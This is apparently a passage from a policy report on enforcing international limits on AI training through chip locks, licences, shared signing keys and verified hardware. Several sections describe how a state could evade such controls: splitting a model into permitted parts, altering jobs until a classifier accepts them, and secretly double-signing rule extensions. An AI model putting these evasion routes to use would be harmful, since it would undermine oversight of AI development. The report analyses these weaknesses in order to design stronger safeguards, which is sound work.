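The design exploits a difference between training a model and using it. During training, chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model. If the model has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and each parameter's update takes one byte, one exchange is 1,000 gigabytes. This takes about a second over the H100's fastest links, which carry 900 gigabytes a second. It takes 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second, a ceiling for connections outside a pod taken from a US Commerce Department request for comment. Answering a user's question requires only a few bytes per word, so a slow link hardly matters. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this one of the more promising methods for telling training from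 use. They give the example of a pod of 128 chips with just enough outside bandwidth for text, and think minor modifications to existing technology would probably suffice if inspectors had physical access.

A pod of 128 chips from the example fleet would need about 310 years for the 5 × 10²⁶ run, but many pods could work on it together. Researchers are developing training methods that need far less communication, and Ansari notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, but a leader under a pod limit would have a strong reason to improve the methods. O'Gara and colleagues add that a few compromised chips could connect pods, which would be much cheaper than breaking the lock on every chip. Chips in large clusters also fail regularly, so a fixed set needs a safe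 procedure for admitting replacements.

### Limits on location

A location limit makes a chip slow down or stop unless it can show that it is in an allowed place. A server in a known position sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. If the owner delays the reply, the server can treat the chip as outside the allowed area and refuse permission. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

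Location verification was designed for exporters, who mainly want to know which country a chip is in. The leader's chips are supposed to stay in the leader's country, so the rival needs to know whether they are still in the declared data centre. Petrie and colleagues note that a server very close to a chip can locate it precisely, so the rival or a neutral party would need a trusted server at or beside each site. This would help detect chips moved to a secret site, because they would fail their next test, but it would not show what the chips were computing. It also needs a network connection, and operators may want to keep their most sensitive data centres off outside networks.

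American chipmakers may have to build in location checks for other reasons. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would require security mechanisms, possibly including regular location checks, on exported AI chips. A leading state whose industry already made such chips could use them at home at little extra cost.

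### Full rulesets

A guarantee processor could enforce the run limit directly by tracking the work that goes into a model from chip to chip. Ordinary jobs that met the rules would start immediately, without a request. The leader would need signatures only to change the rules or to get an exception for a particular run.

Petrie and Aarne set out a method for counting operations across many chips:

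1. Each chip switches off and on again, which clears its memory, and its guarantee processor starts counting from zero.
2. When a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a log of every chip whose work could have contributed to the data, with the number of operations each one had done.
3. The receiving guarantee processor adds any new chips to its own log. If both logs include the same chip, it keeps the higher number.
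4. The sum of the log is the largest number of operations that could have gone into the data. If further work would push the sum over the limit, the guarantee processor blocks it.

The log keeps a separate number for each chip to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. A single running total would add the returned 3,000 to the original 2,000 and give 5,000, when the true figure is 3,000. The full log for a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

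The leader could still try to disguise a half-trained model as ordinary outside data and start a "new" run with it. Petrie and Aarne propose that outside data should either come with an auditor's confirmation of its origin or wait before the chips may use it. In their example, with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, reaching 10²⁷ operations in stages would take at least 30 months. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop the leader from combining simultaneous runs.

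Besides counting, a ruleset could require a standard test at regular intervals during training and halt the run if the model scored too high, or it could keep a finished model from leaving approved chips. To enforce such rules, the guarantee processor needs a reliable record of each calculation, which it could check by repeating a random sample of the work. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 chips would generate about a gigabyte of these records every second, so the guarantee processors would have to share the checking and pass on summaries.

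### How soon each option could be ready

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale. The top rating is for mechanisms that are already deployable. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research, "needs R&D" mechanisms are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" mechanisms are ones that nobody has shown a clear way to build. None of the options here gets the top rating in the form the offer would need.

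| Mechanism | Rating by Ansari | Published estimates of time |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of whole training runs | Needs R&D | Near-term if auditors read the logs themselves |
| Usage cap with a secure meter | Needs R&D | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread |
| Operating licence | Near-term with existing security features; needs R&D to withstand a state | Within a year as a firmware update on suitable chips |
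| Fixed set | Speculative on the chip; near-term for outside limits on cluster size | None |
| Location limit | Near-term in software; needs R&D with strong protection against tampering | None |
| Full ruleset | Needs R&D | 2 to 4 years if it fits existing chips easily |

These estimates assume that someone is working seriously on the problem. A full ruleset would take longer if makers had to build the guarantee processor into new chips. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add it to all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to lose their value for frontier work. A maker starting at the end of 2026 would therefore finish 3.7 to 7.9 years later, between late 2030 and late 2034. If the number of chips grew more slowly, older chips would matter for longer and the wait would increase.

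A quicker route is to add the guarantee processor to existing servers. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing or reprogramming the network interface controller, which connects each chip to the wider cluster, because most data from a large run pass through it. They sketch a project costing $10 million to $100 million, very little compared with the price of a large data centre. The leader could therefore start with frequent inspections and licences delivered by firmware, and move to stronger mechanisms as they became available. Even the early version would need new work on signatures, since according to Ansari nobody has built a prototype that requires several parties to approve a training run.

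### Why a fixed cap loosens

A fixed cap weakens as methods improve, probably faster than under the yearly halving assumed earlier. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to 14 months. That is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

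At a rate of 3 times a year, close to the central estimate, the same number of operations would achieve nine times as much after two years. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would then produce a model that would have needed 4.5 × 10²⁷ at the start. To hold the leader to the original level of capability, the cap would have to fall to about 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which the example fleet can perform in 16 days. A 30-day licence that once covered a fifth of the forbidden run would now cover all of it, with 14 days left.

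The uncertainty makes it hard to correct for this in advance. If the computing required halved every 14 months, the cap would need to fall by a factor of about 3.3 over two years. If it halved every five months, the factor would be about 28. The leader's developers would know their latest methods and the rival would not, so the two governments would probably disagree about the right figure. They could agree on a schedule that lowered the cap automatically, for example by a factor of 1.7 every six months, or about 3 a year. The leader would lose out if progress were slower than the schedule assumed, and the rival would lose out if it were faster.

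Training thresholds also have loopholes, and Ansari summarises four that Pistillo and Villalobos found. Developers can improve a model through further training that stays below the threshold, transfer abilities from a larger model to a new one, enlarge a model after its initial training, or let a finished model use more computing each time it answers. The last method moves work out of training, so a run limit would miss it and only the total limit would restrict it at all. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may eventually have to focus on the use of models or on the later stages of training.

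### Telling dangerous computation from harmless computation

A better rule would block only dangerous work, but a chip cannot detect how its results will be used. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, which is the same calculation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

A more modest aim is to recognise the type of work, for example by telling training from other uses. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Those results came from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against owners who deliberately disguise their work. Even without cheating, a 5% error rate would mean 500 mistakes in every 10,000 jobs. Some of those mistakes would block harmless jobs, and the leader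 might have to reveal confidential work to get them running again.

The error rate would probably be much worse against a determined state. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner could keep altering a forbidden job until the classifier accepted it. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but the leader and the rival would both want to examine any program that could shut down a data centre, and a leader with a copy could test altered jobs in private. Petrie and Aarne suggest periodically updating the classifier and running the new version on old records, so that a cheat could never be sure of having escaped detection. This would deter a leader that feared exposure, but it would not stop the job from running in the first place.

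The leader could also divide a forbidden system into permitted parts. Some AI systems consist of several neural networks, each specialised in certain inputs, and a router that sends each question to the right ones. The networks hardly need to communicate, so a guarantee processor could not easily detect that one of them belonged to a larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect smaller parts to perform worse, so they think size limits could still work if the designers set them low enough. They also suggest having developers report basic facts about their training runs, so that a regulator could notice many similar runs happening at once.

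All this favours crude rules in the leader's offer. A rule based on counting operations blocks some harmless work and misses some dangerous work, but both governments can check the count.

### What the chips may always do

Crude rules and expiring licences could shut down useful services along with dangerous ones. Petrie and colleagues propose a baseline ruleset, a simple set of permissions that the chip falls back on when its licence or main ruleset expires. They compare it to a "bill of rights" for the chip's owner, because no keyholder could withdraw it.

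One version would always allow jobs on small clusters with little outside bandwidth, on the grounds that anyone can get a few unrestricted chips anyway. Another would always allow jobs that the authorities had signed as safe, such as running a specified model with its safeguards in place, or a common scientific simulation. Most of the chips that serve users could then work without a licence, and the leader would need one only for general-purpose computing. But signing a model as safe is risky if nobody can revoke the signature, because people may discover the model's dangers long after its release.

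The fallback level determines how much the rival's signature matters. Suppose the fallback let every pod of 128 chips keep running at full speed. The example fleet would divide into about 780 pods, none of which could train a frontier model alone within a human lifetime. Together, though, they would still do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The leader could use them all to run its existing models, including AI research assistants, so the run limit would still hold but the total limit would have no effect. RAND's fallback of 1% on every chip would protect the total limit but leave the leader very little computing power for hospitals and businesses.

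One compromise would be to let a tenth of the chips, identified in advance, keep running small jobs and to slow the rest to 1% of normal speed. The leader would keep about 11% of its computing, which it could reserve for essential services. The parties would have to negotiate the exact share, and it would probably be among the hardest numbers to agree on.

A further problem with a permanent baseline, Petrie and Aarne point out, is that nobody could fix a security flaw in it without the chip owner's cooperation. In this offer the owner is the leader, which would have little reason to cooperate if the flaw let it do more than the agreement allowed.

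## Deciding who holds the keys

The fallback level determines how much a missing signature would hurt the leader, and the two sides must also agree whose signatures count. The lock binds the leader only if the leader cannot unlock its chips alone, and the leader is safe from having them switched off only if someone other than the rival can join it in renewing its licences.

A chip that stores several public keys can use k-of-n signing, in which any k of n keyholders must sign an instruction before the chip accepts it. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for the check. The chip computes a fingerprint of the new instruction, a number that changes if anyone alters the text. It then goes through the signatures, ignoring any from a party not on its list and any second signature from the same party. It checks the rest against the stored public keys and accepts the instruction once it has counted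 k valid ones. Secure boot already checks a single signature in much the same way, so adding the count is comparatively easy.

### Four ways to share the keys

| Who must sign | Can the leader unlock alone? | Can the leader renew without the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Leader only | Yes | Yes |
| Rival only | No | No |
| Leader and rival (2-of-2) | No | No |
| Any two of leader, rival and neutral party (2-of-3) | No | Yes, if the neutral party signs |

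A leader-only key lets a government control its own companies, but it gives a foreign state no assurance beyond the government's promise. A rival-only key binds the leader completely, and it also lets the rival send its own instructions, such as a lower cap. A dual key stops the rival from changing the rules alone. The rival can still refuse to renew licences, however, and once those run out, refusing does as much damage as sending an order.

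Only the 2-of-3 arrangement meets both conditions, and it does so entirely because of the neutral party, whose signature decides the matter whenever the leader and the rival disagree. If the neutral always sided with the leader, the two of them could unlock the chips without the rival, and the arrangement would work like a leader-only key. If it always sided with the rival, those two could withhold licences from the leader or impose new rules on it, as the rival could with a rival-only key.

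Adding keyholders can make the result depend less on one party. Suppose there are seven, any four of whom can sign, and that the leader and the rival can each count on two votes, including their own. The leader then needs signatures from two of the three independent keyholders to renew. If each of these would give in to pressure from the rival 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two would give in and block renewal is about 3%. With a single neutral keyholder in a 2-of-3 scheme, it would be 10%. The improvement disappears if the same threat works on all three, which is a real possibility when a great power makes the threat.

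In general, the leader and its dependable supporters must hold fewer than k votes, and the rival and its supporters no more than n − k. Aarne and Petrie warn that the others could collude against a state without a blocking share, but they put that share at n − k votes, which is one too few. In a 4-of-7 scheme, three refusals still leave four parties who can sign, so blocking takes four.

### Separating new rules from renewals

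Unlocking and renewing are different acts, and the number of signatures needed for one need not apply to the other. The main published scheme, in an appendix to Aarne and Petrie's report, relies on this. It is a proposal for an agreement among several states, and nobody has built it. It has three parts:

1. A small set of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, must all sign any change to the chips' rules. The makers put the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor during assembly.
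2. Each version of the rules has a limited life, for example three months, which a clock on the device tracks. When it runs out, the device locks down or falls back to a baseline.
3. Some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current version if they cannot all agree on a new one.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier design by the same group, which also had three-month updates but let a quorum of k out of n parties approve them. Aarne and Petrie explain that great powers may need unanimity because a controlling majority could write a rule that throttled a type of chip used mainly by one state, or pressure a leading developer into sharing its technology. Any state strong enough to insist on a veto would therefore probably do so. Unanimity also means that rules change slowly and that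 the approver least worried about AI decides how strict they can become. Adding approvers makes both problems worse.

If the leader's offer used this scheme, the leader, the rival and the neutral party would all have to sign any new rules, but any two of them could extend the old ones. The leader will always want to extend, so in practice it would need one of the other two to sign. This is considerably better than plain 2-of-3, because a neutral party that favoured the leader could keep the chips running only under limits the rival had already signed.

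The rival would still lose something with each extension, because a fixed cap loosens over time. At the threefold yearly improvement used earlier, each three-month extension of an old cap lets the leader achieve about 1.3 times as much under it. The leader could therefore refuse every new version and rely on the neutral to extend the old one. One answer is to write a schedule for lowering the cap into the original rules, so that an extension also continues lowering the cap.

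The three-month period suits chips that recognise and block a forbidden run by themselves, but it would be too long for simpler chips that only check for a current licence. The example fleet could do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or 62% of the forbidden 145-day run, on a single permission. Aarne and Petrie would also start with shorter periods, perhaps a month, so that the approvers could quickly repair faults in the first versions.

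### Holdout and collusion

If every approver must sign the next version before the current one expires, and nobody can extend the current one, a single approver can hold out until the deadline and demand concessions. In the agreement that Aarne and Petrie have in mind, the holdout's own chips would lock down too, which gives it some reason to settle. Under the leader's one-sided offer, the rival's chips have no lock, so the rival loses nothing by waiting.

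The extension rule is meant to remove this weapon, and its effect depends on how many signatures it takes.

| Signatures needed to extend | Who can keep the leader's chips running | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | The leader alone | Nobody |
| Two of three | The leader with either of the others | Rival and neutral together |
| All three | Only all three together | Any one of them |

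If only one signature were required, the rival and the neutral could never extract concessions from the leader by withholding theirs. The leader would still be bound by the original rules because it could not change them alone, but the rival could not use the keys to respond to a breach. Aarne and Petrie worry that if two signatures were required, two approvers could collude to make demands of the third. The rival and the neutral could together withhold their signatures until the leader shared its models or gave way on an unrelated dispute.

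Not everyone would regard such leverage as a fault, since it is the purpose of Aarne and Petrie's mutual veto. They also consider letting every approver keep a full veto over renewals. This would be most workable if the veto covered only chips used for research and development, while chips that serve users ran permanently under a baseline ruleset that prevented them from doing research. That would make the two-signature rule in the leader's offer much less dangerous, since the worst the rival and neutral could do would be to stop research. But the chips would have to distinguish research from serving users, and the classifiers described earlier may not manage that against a determined owner.

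Another option is to let any one of several foreign keyholders renew a licence, so the leader's chips would stop only if all of them refused. Aarne and Petrie suggest something similar for licences in general, where a signature from any one of a set of major states would be enough. The leader must not be in the set, or it could renew its own licences. Even then, it would need only one ally among the keyholders, and a leading state usually has several, so this option protects the leader well but is a weak check on it.

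### Secret double signing

The extension rule also gives the leader a way to cheat. Suppose version A of the rules expires on 31 March. In March all three keyholders sign version B, which has a lower cap, and the leader installs it in every inspected data centre. The leader and a compliant neutral then secretly sign a three-month extension of version A and load it onto 20,000 chips elsewhere. Those chips accept the extension because it has two valid signatures and they cannot detect that version B exists. If one signature were enough to extend, the leader could do this alone.

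Aarne and Petrie's first remedy is to require more signatures for an extension, which brings back the danger of a holdout. Their second is attestation, in which each chip proves which version it is running and refuses to go back to an older one after an update. This works only for chips that the leader presents for checking, and the leader could claim that the 20,000 were lost in transit.

The third remedy applies to the signing devices instead of the chips. Each keyholder would keep its private key inside a guarantee processor that stamped every permission with a serial number or time and refused to sign two that conflicted. No such device exists, and Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. Petrie and Aarne point out that anyone can prove a keyholder signed something by showing the signature, but proving that it did not sign would probably take hardware-backed evidence from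 every device that contains the private key. The proof would fail if there were an unrecorded copy of the key.

Refusing to go back to old versions creates a smaller problem of timing. If several states lock their chips, one could delay installing a stricter version until the others had installed it, and for a while it alone could do what the new rules forbid. If only the leader locks its chips, it could delay for as long as its current permission lasts. The keyholders could limit this by making each new version take effect on the day the old one expires, so that nobody gains from installing late.

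### A keyholder that has escaped the lock

The most dangerous keyholder in Aarne and Petrie's analysis is one that has found a way around the lock on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign anything for the others, whose chips would shut down while its own kept working. They think the mere possibility of this might make major states reject the arrangement.

Under the leader's offer, the rival is in a similar position from the first day, so the second condition of the test matters a great deal. Unless a second party can renew, the leader would be giving the rival an advantage that Aarne and Petrie expect a state could get only through a secret technical breakthrough.

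An escaped leader, by contrast, would keep signing extensions and appear content, because it would want the flawed rules to last as long as possible. If the rival or the neutral found the flaw and wrote a repair, the leader could refuse to sign it, since all three must approve new rules. The neutral would then have to refuse extensions until the leader accepted the repair. Refusing might be the most important thing the neutral ever does, and it would have to do so while the leader insisted that the repair was a trick to cripple its industry.

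Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, which could make such a standoff less likely. Rewriting the whole system could require a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a setting within a range fixed in advance. The rival and the neutral party could then lower the leader's cap by up to an agreed amount without the leader's signature, so they could respond without shutting everything down. However, a security repair usually changes the program itself, and a chip cannot distinguish a genuine repair from a new restriction with the same label.

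### Who could be neutral

Nobody has yet proposed a particular body to hold the keys to a leading state's chips. The closest candidates come from plans for other tasks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safeguards and inspects for compliance. The proposed agency would set standards and audit states, so it would already have much of the evidence a keyholder needs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a Global AI Oversight Council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations to set rules for chip exports, while national agencies issue the licences.

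Some of these hosts are more neutral than others. The G7 consists of the United States and its close allies, so with the United States as leader and China as rival, China would probably count a G7 key as a second American key. The United Nations includes both countries, but its Security Council often cannot act when they disagree. If the keyholder signs only after reaching a decision, a deadlock has the same effect as siding with the rival. The body could instead sign automatically unless its members voted to refuse, but a deadlock would then favour the leader, so the default might matter more than who the members are.

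Another possible neutral is a bloc of smaller states. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such a bloc could act as one approver, which would give its members a reason to join. They add that major multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. A company is a poor choice for the leader's offer, though, since its home government can usually order it to sign or forbid it from signing. The states that make chips and chipmaking equipment, such as Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, have more leverage over the leader than most. But several of them depend on the United States for their defence, so a rival would again have reason to doubt their neutrality.

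The neutral would also have to stay independent. A small state that could resist the leader today might not be able to once AI had made the leader several times richer, which is also when the leader would gain most from buying or coercing it. This is the same commitment problem in a third country. A neutral made up of several states with different patrons would be harder to capture. It would also help if the neutral kept its signing device out of both powers' reach and if neither power paid most of its budget, though these are untested inferences.

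### What real shared keys show

Governments have shared control of dangerous equipment before. The closest military case is the Thor missile, an American nuclear missile that the Royal Air Force operated from bases in England between 1958 and 1963. The two governments agreed that a launch would require a joint decision. Britain owned the missiles and supplied the crews, while the United States kept ownership and custody of the warheads. A British officer's key controlled the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

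Britain thus accepted a foreign key over missiles that it owned and kept on its own soil, which makes this the closest case to the leader's offer. The main difference is motive. The United States, an ally that had supplied the missiles, wanted to keep control of its own warheads, and Britain was not trying to reassure an enemy. The American key also applied only to the Thor missiles and not to Britain's own nuclear bombs on its V-bombers, much as a chip lock does not constrain chips that lack it. The dual key let either government prevent a launch. Both wanted that for a missile, but it would be dangerous for computers that a leader needs every day.

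Permissive action links are a worse match. They are coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, partly because allied forces were to use some of the weapons in a war. The weapons will not arm without the right code, which the United States controls. But the United States also owns the weapons and designed the locks, so nothing stops it from removing the locks. The arrangement has the same structure as a lock on exported chips. It is evidence that a state can keep control of equipment stationed abroad, often close to foreign forces, but not that a state can bind itself.

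The best documented shared key protects the domain name system, the internet's directory, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures guard the system's answers against forgery, and the chain of signatures starts with a single key for the root zone, the top level of the directory. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the American non-profit ICANN, keeps this key as part of the set of functions known as IANA.

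PTI cannot use the key alone. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the hardware that holds it. They must come from separate organisations unconnected with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone file. The officers' cards all have the same PIN, 11223344, which is published in the policy, so the protection comes from the cards themselves and the locked boxes that hold them. Each officer carries a physical key to one of the boxes.

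ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) also requires at least seven trusted people in four roles to reach and use the key. Assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest, ICANN estimates the chance of finding a group able to collude at less than one in a million. On the same assumption, the chance that at least three of the seven officers in the three-of-seven rule are dishonest is about 0.4%, so the rest of the protection comes from the other people who control the room and the safes. The calculation also assumes that each person's dishonesty is independent of the others', which would be badly wrong for officials of one government who had all received the same order.

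The root zone's routine is much like that of the proposed lock. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists about four ceremonies a year, each usually signing what the root zone needs for three months. No signature may be valid for more than 21 days or expire more than 180 days ahead. If outsiders stopped attending, the system would eventually halt, just as the chips would if keyholders stopped signing.

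PTI has tried to guard against that danger. Since April 2020, its policy has allowed extra signatures to be made further in advance if there is reason to fear that later ceremonies cannot take place. PTI stores them until they are due, after executives at both PTI and Verisign have approved. This keeps the directory working through an emergency, but the outside officers have already given up their power to refuse for that period. A leader might ask for a similar reserve of signed licences in case of a disaster. Whoever stored the reserve would control the lock for as long as it lasted, so the neutral would have to store it.

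The resemblance to a foreign key is weaker in other ways. The outsiders are private individuals, the equipment stays in PTI's own buildings, and no government gives up any power. PTI also wants the arrangement to work, because its usefulness depends on public trust. Computers all over the world check signatures with the root zone's public key, and their owners can stop trusting that key if PTI misbehaves. In a chip lock, the leader owns every chip that checks the signatures, so no outside computer would reject a false one.

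### Making, keeping and losing keys

Foreign keyholders could follow most of the procedures used for the DNS root zone. A keyholder would generate its key inside a hardware security module, at a ceremony planned in advance, and give only the public key to the chipmaker. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), staff of ICANN and Verisign, community representatives, external auditors and sometimes guests attend the root zone's ceremonies, which are held both to produce the signatures and to allow open witnessing.

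For the chip lock, witnesses from all three parties could watch the neutral generate its key, since the leader and the rival each need to know that the other did not receive a copy. The rival would probably not want the leader's officials in its own key facility. They are also less necessary there, because the leader mainly needs to know that the rival's public key works, and a test signature would show that.

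At the ceremony, PTI makes backup copies of the root zone key for each of its secure facilities and seals them in numbered tamper-evident bags. It may not use the key until every copy has arrived, and if it loses track of a copy in transit, it must treat the key as compromised. Five of seven outside holders must combine their shares to rebuild the separate key that encrypts the backups, and each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share.

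This last technique, secret sharing, divides one key into pieces. It suits people who work for the same cause but would be a bad way to divide power between rivals, because enough pieces have to be combined in one machine, and somebody owns that machine. The leader, the rival and the neutral should each have a complete key, and the chip should count the signatures. Each of them could then use secret sharing internally, so that no single official could sign alone or lose the key.

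Losing a key can be as damaging as having it stolen. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the key, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the results. According to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, one trustee irretrievably lost his part, and the association, whose members are professional cryptographers, had to annul the election. For the repeat, it required only two of the three parts. The original rule had a sensible purpose, to stop two trustees from colluding to read individual votes, but nobody had planned for an honest mistake.

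The same mistake would be worse in a chip lock, because the list of accepted public keys is part of the rules. Petrie and Aarne note that an update can change who may sign and how many signatures are needed. If any two of the three keyholders could make such an update, the leader and a pliable neutral could replace the rival's key with a second key of the leader's. The leader would then hold two of the three keys and could unlock its chips alone. Changes to the list must therefore require all three signatures. But if the rival loses its key, it cannot sign the update that would replace it, and the rules can never be changed again.

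One solution is for each keyholder to register a spare public key at the start and keep the matching private key in a different place, with the chips counting the main and spare keys as one signer. A hierarchy of keys would also help. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), which examines the security hardware in cars, describes carmakers using a root key to authorise intermediate keys, which then sign the firmware. Keyholders could do the same, using the root key only for rare changes and intermediate keys for the quarterly extensions. If an intermediate key were lost or stolen, the keyholder could cancel it and authorise another.

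Key theft would mainly help the leader. With a stolen copy of the rival's key, it could forge the rival's consent, and with the neutral's key too, it could write its own rules. *Automotive HSMs* warns that a stolen signing key can spread malicious firmware that every vehicle accepts as genuine, and every locked chip would likewise accept a forged permission. If the chips' attestations included the signatures on their current permission, a keyholder might notice a forgery by comparing them with its own records. But the leader would use the forged permission only on chips it kept out of the reports.

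If the rival wants to stop the leader's chips, it would do better to destroy the neutral's signing device than to steal a key. A stolen key would not help, because the chips stop when signatures are missing. With the device destroyed, the rival could shut the leader down just by refusing to sign. The neutral can guard against this by keeping copies of the device in several countries, but each copy gives the leader another target to steal from and gives the neutral another device to account for when it has to prove that it never signed a secret extension.

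Keys can also be broken without being stolen. The root zone uses a 2,048-bit RSA key with an expected life of about five years, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out a private key of this kind from its public key. Petrie and Aarne recommend signature methods designed to resist quantum computers, and add that AI might speed up the arrival of those computers. If it did, the leading AI state would be among the first to benefit, and could then forge every foreign signature its chips accept.

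## Proving to the rival that the lock is genuine

A foreign signature protects the rival only if the leader's chips check for it and stop working without it. The rival has good reason to doubt that they do, because the leader and companies friendly to it control every step from design to data centre. Most users of secure hardware can trust at least one of the designer, the manufacturer and the data-centre operator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), considers the case where all three may work together against the outsider on their government's orders. Several security experts interviewed for the paper said this differs from the threats they usually study.

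The leader could cheat at three points. It could hide a flaw in the design that gives it a secret way around the lock on every chip. It could keep the design sound but alter some chips during manufacture, or secretly copy the private keys that the chips use to sign their reports. Or it could tamper with sound chips after installation. No single check covers all three. Inspectors who take a chip apart and compare it with the blueprint can find a circuit added at the factory. They will miss a flaw in the blueprint itself, because the chip will match it, and they cannot find tampering that happens after the inspection.

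### Flaws in the design

The best-known suspected case of a deliberate design flaw is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the unpredictable numbers that encryption depends on. The US standards agency NIST published it in 2006, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, had helped write it. The standard contained two fixed constants whose origin nobody explained. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that made the output predictable. Outsiders could not tell from the published standard whether anyone had done so.

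The generator stayed in use for another six years, during which anyone who held the secret number could have predicted its output with very little computation. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden linked the NSA to the weakness. NIST replied that it would not deliberately weaken a standard, but advised against using the generator and later withdrew it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one product. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator.

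Publishing a design is not enough to reassure a rival, which also needs reasons for each choice. Aarne and Petrie give the example of the DES cipher, a standard that people suspected the NSA of weakening. Around 1990 academics discovered a new kind of attack, and the cipher's tables, which had aroused much of the suspicion, turned out to resist it. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether the tables hid an improvement or a weakness. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that the lock's designers justify every choice to foreign reviewers, who would treat any choice without a good reason as a possible backdoor.

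A leader that plants a flaw also risks someone else using it. In 2015 the network-equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Outside researchers concluded that an intruder had replaced a constant in the firewalls' random-number generator, Dual_EC, and had probably taken over a backdoor that already existed.

The leader could start from an existing security chip, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial designs would be good enough. Chipmakers usually plan for weaker attackers and hurry products to market, and buyers can't easily judge the result. Publicly developed projects look more promising. Examples are OpenTitan and Caliptra, two designs for the small security circuits that anchor trust in a larger chip, and seL4, an operating-system core with a mathematical proof that its code matches its specification. Such projects have had little money, but governments could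 provide more. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) suggests large prizes for anyone who finds a flaw, since outsiders may notice things that even two great powers miss.

The leader would not have to publish the design of the whole accelerator. Petrie and Aarne argue that the guarantee processor can be small and simple enough to publish without giving away trade secrets. Baker and colleagues add that the rival must also confirm that the published circuit actually controls the rest of the chip, since even a flawless security circuit could be a decoy with no effect on the accelerator.

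If the rival still suspects the design, the two states could develop a new one together. American and Soviet technical teams collaborated on nuclear verification during the Cold War. Harack and colleagues point out that work on the equipment for checking missiles as they left a Soviet plant began years before the 1987 treaty that relied on it. Joint design would be slow, but it would let each side reject anything the other could not explain. Aarne and Petrie think joint design matters most for the tamper-protected enclosure, because physical security is a less mature science than cryptography and offers fewer ways to prove that a design is sound.

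### Two processors and nested enclosures

States that cannot work together could instead use Aarne and Petrie's redundant design, in which each bloc designs and makes its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything passes through both processors, and the device locks down if their outputs differ. If the leader's offer used this design, a hidden flaw in the leader's processor would not be enough to let a forbidden run through, because the rival's processor would still block it. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

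The weak point is the part that compares the two outputs. If the leader could replace it with one that always reported a match, the second processor would be useless, so the comparison needs an enclosure that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, so that the leader would have to get through the rival's enclosure as well as its own. The processors must also sit on the only route into the accelerator. Otherwise the leader could give both of them the same false data, and their outputs would match even if neither processor had been tampered with.

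Petrie and Aarne also consider using three processors from different makers and letting any two decide. This would stop a single faulty or hostile processor from shutting down the chip, but it would also let the leader's processor and the third one outvote the rival's. The same choice arises with the keys, and it makes little sense to give the rival a veto over signatures if the other two suppliers can override its processor.

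In another arrangement, each bloc would design and make the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie think this could work for enclosures but not for guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw in the licence mechanism might let its maker restrict the other side's chips in unexpected ways. They would limit the danger from a flawed enclosure by keeping its makers away from the installed chips.

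Aarne and Petrie illustrate the cost of this duplication with a rise in security costs from 5% to 10% of the price of the chips. At $30,000 per chip, the 100,000-chip example fleet would cost $3 billion, and the extra 5% would come to $150 million. A leader that wanted to avoid a war would probably pay that.

### Witnessed production

An honest design still has to reach the chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a series of checks during production, which an international body, the member states or both could carry out:

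1. The overseers lock the manufacturing machines to the agreed design, so that making anything else on them requires an inspector's authorisation.
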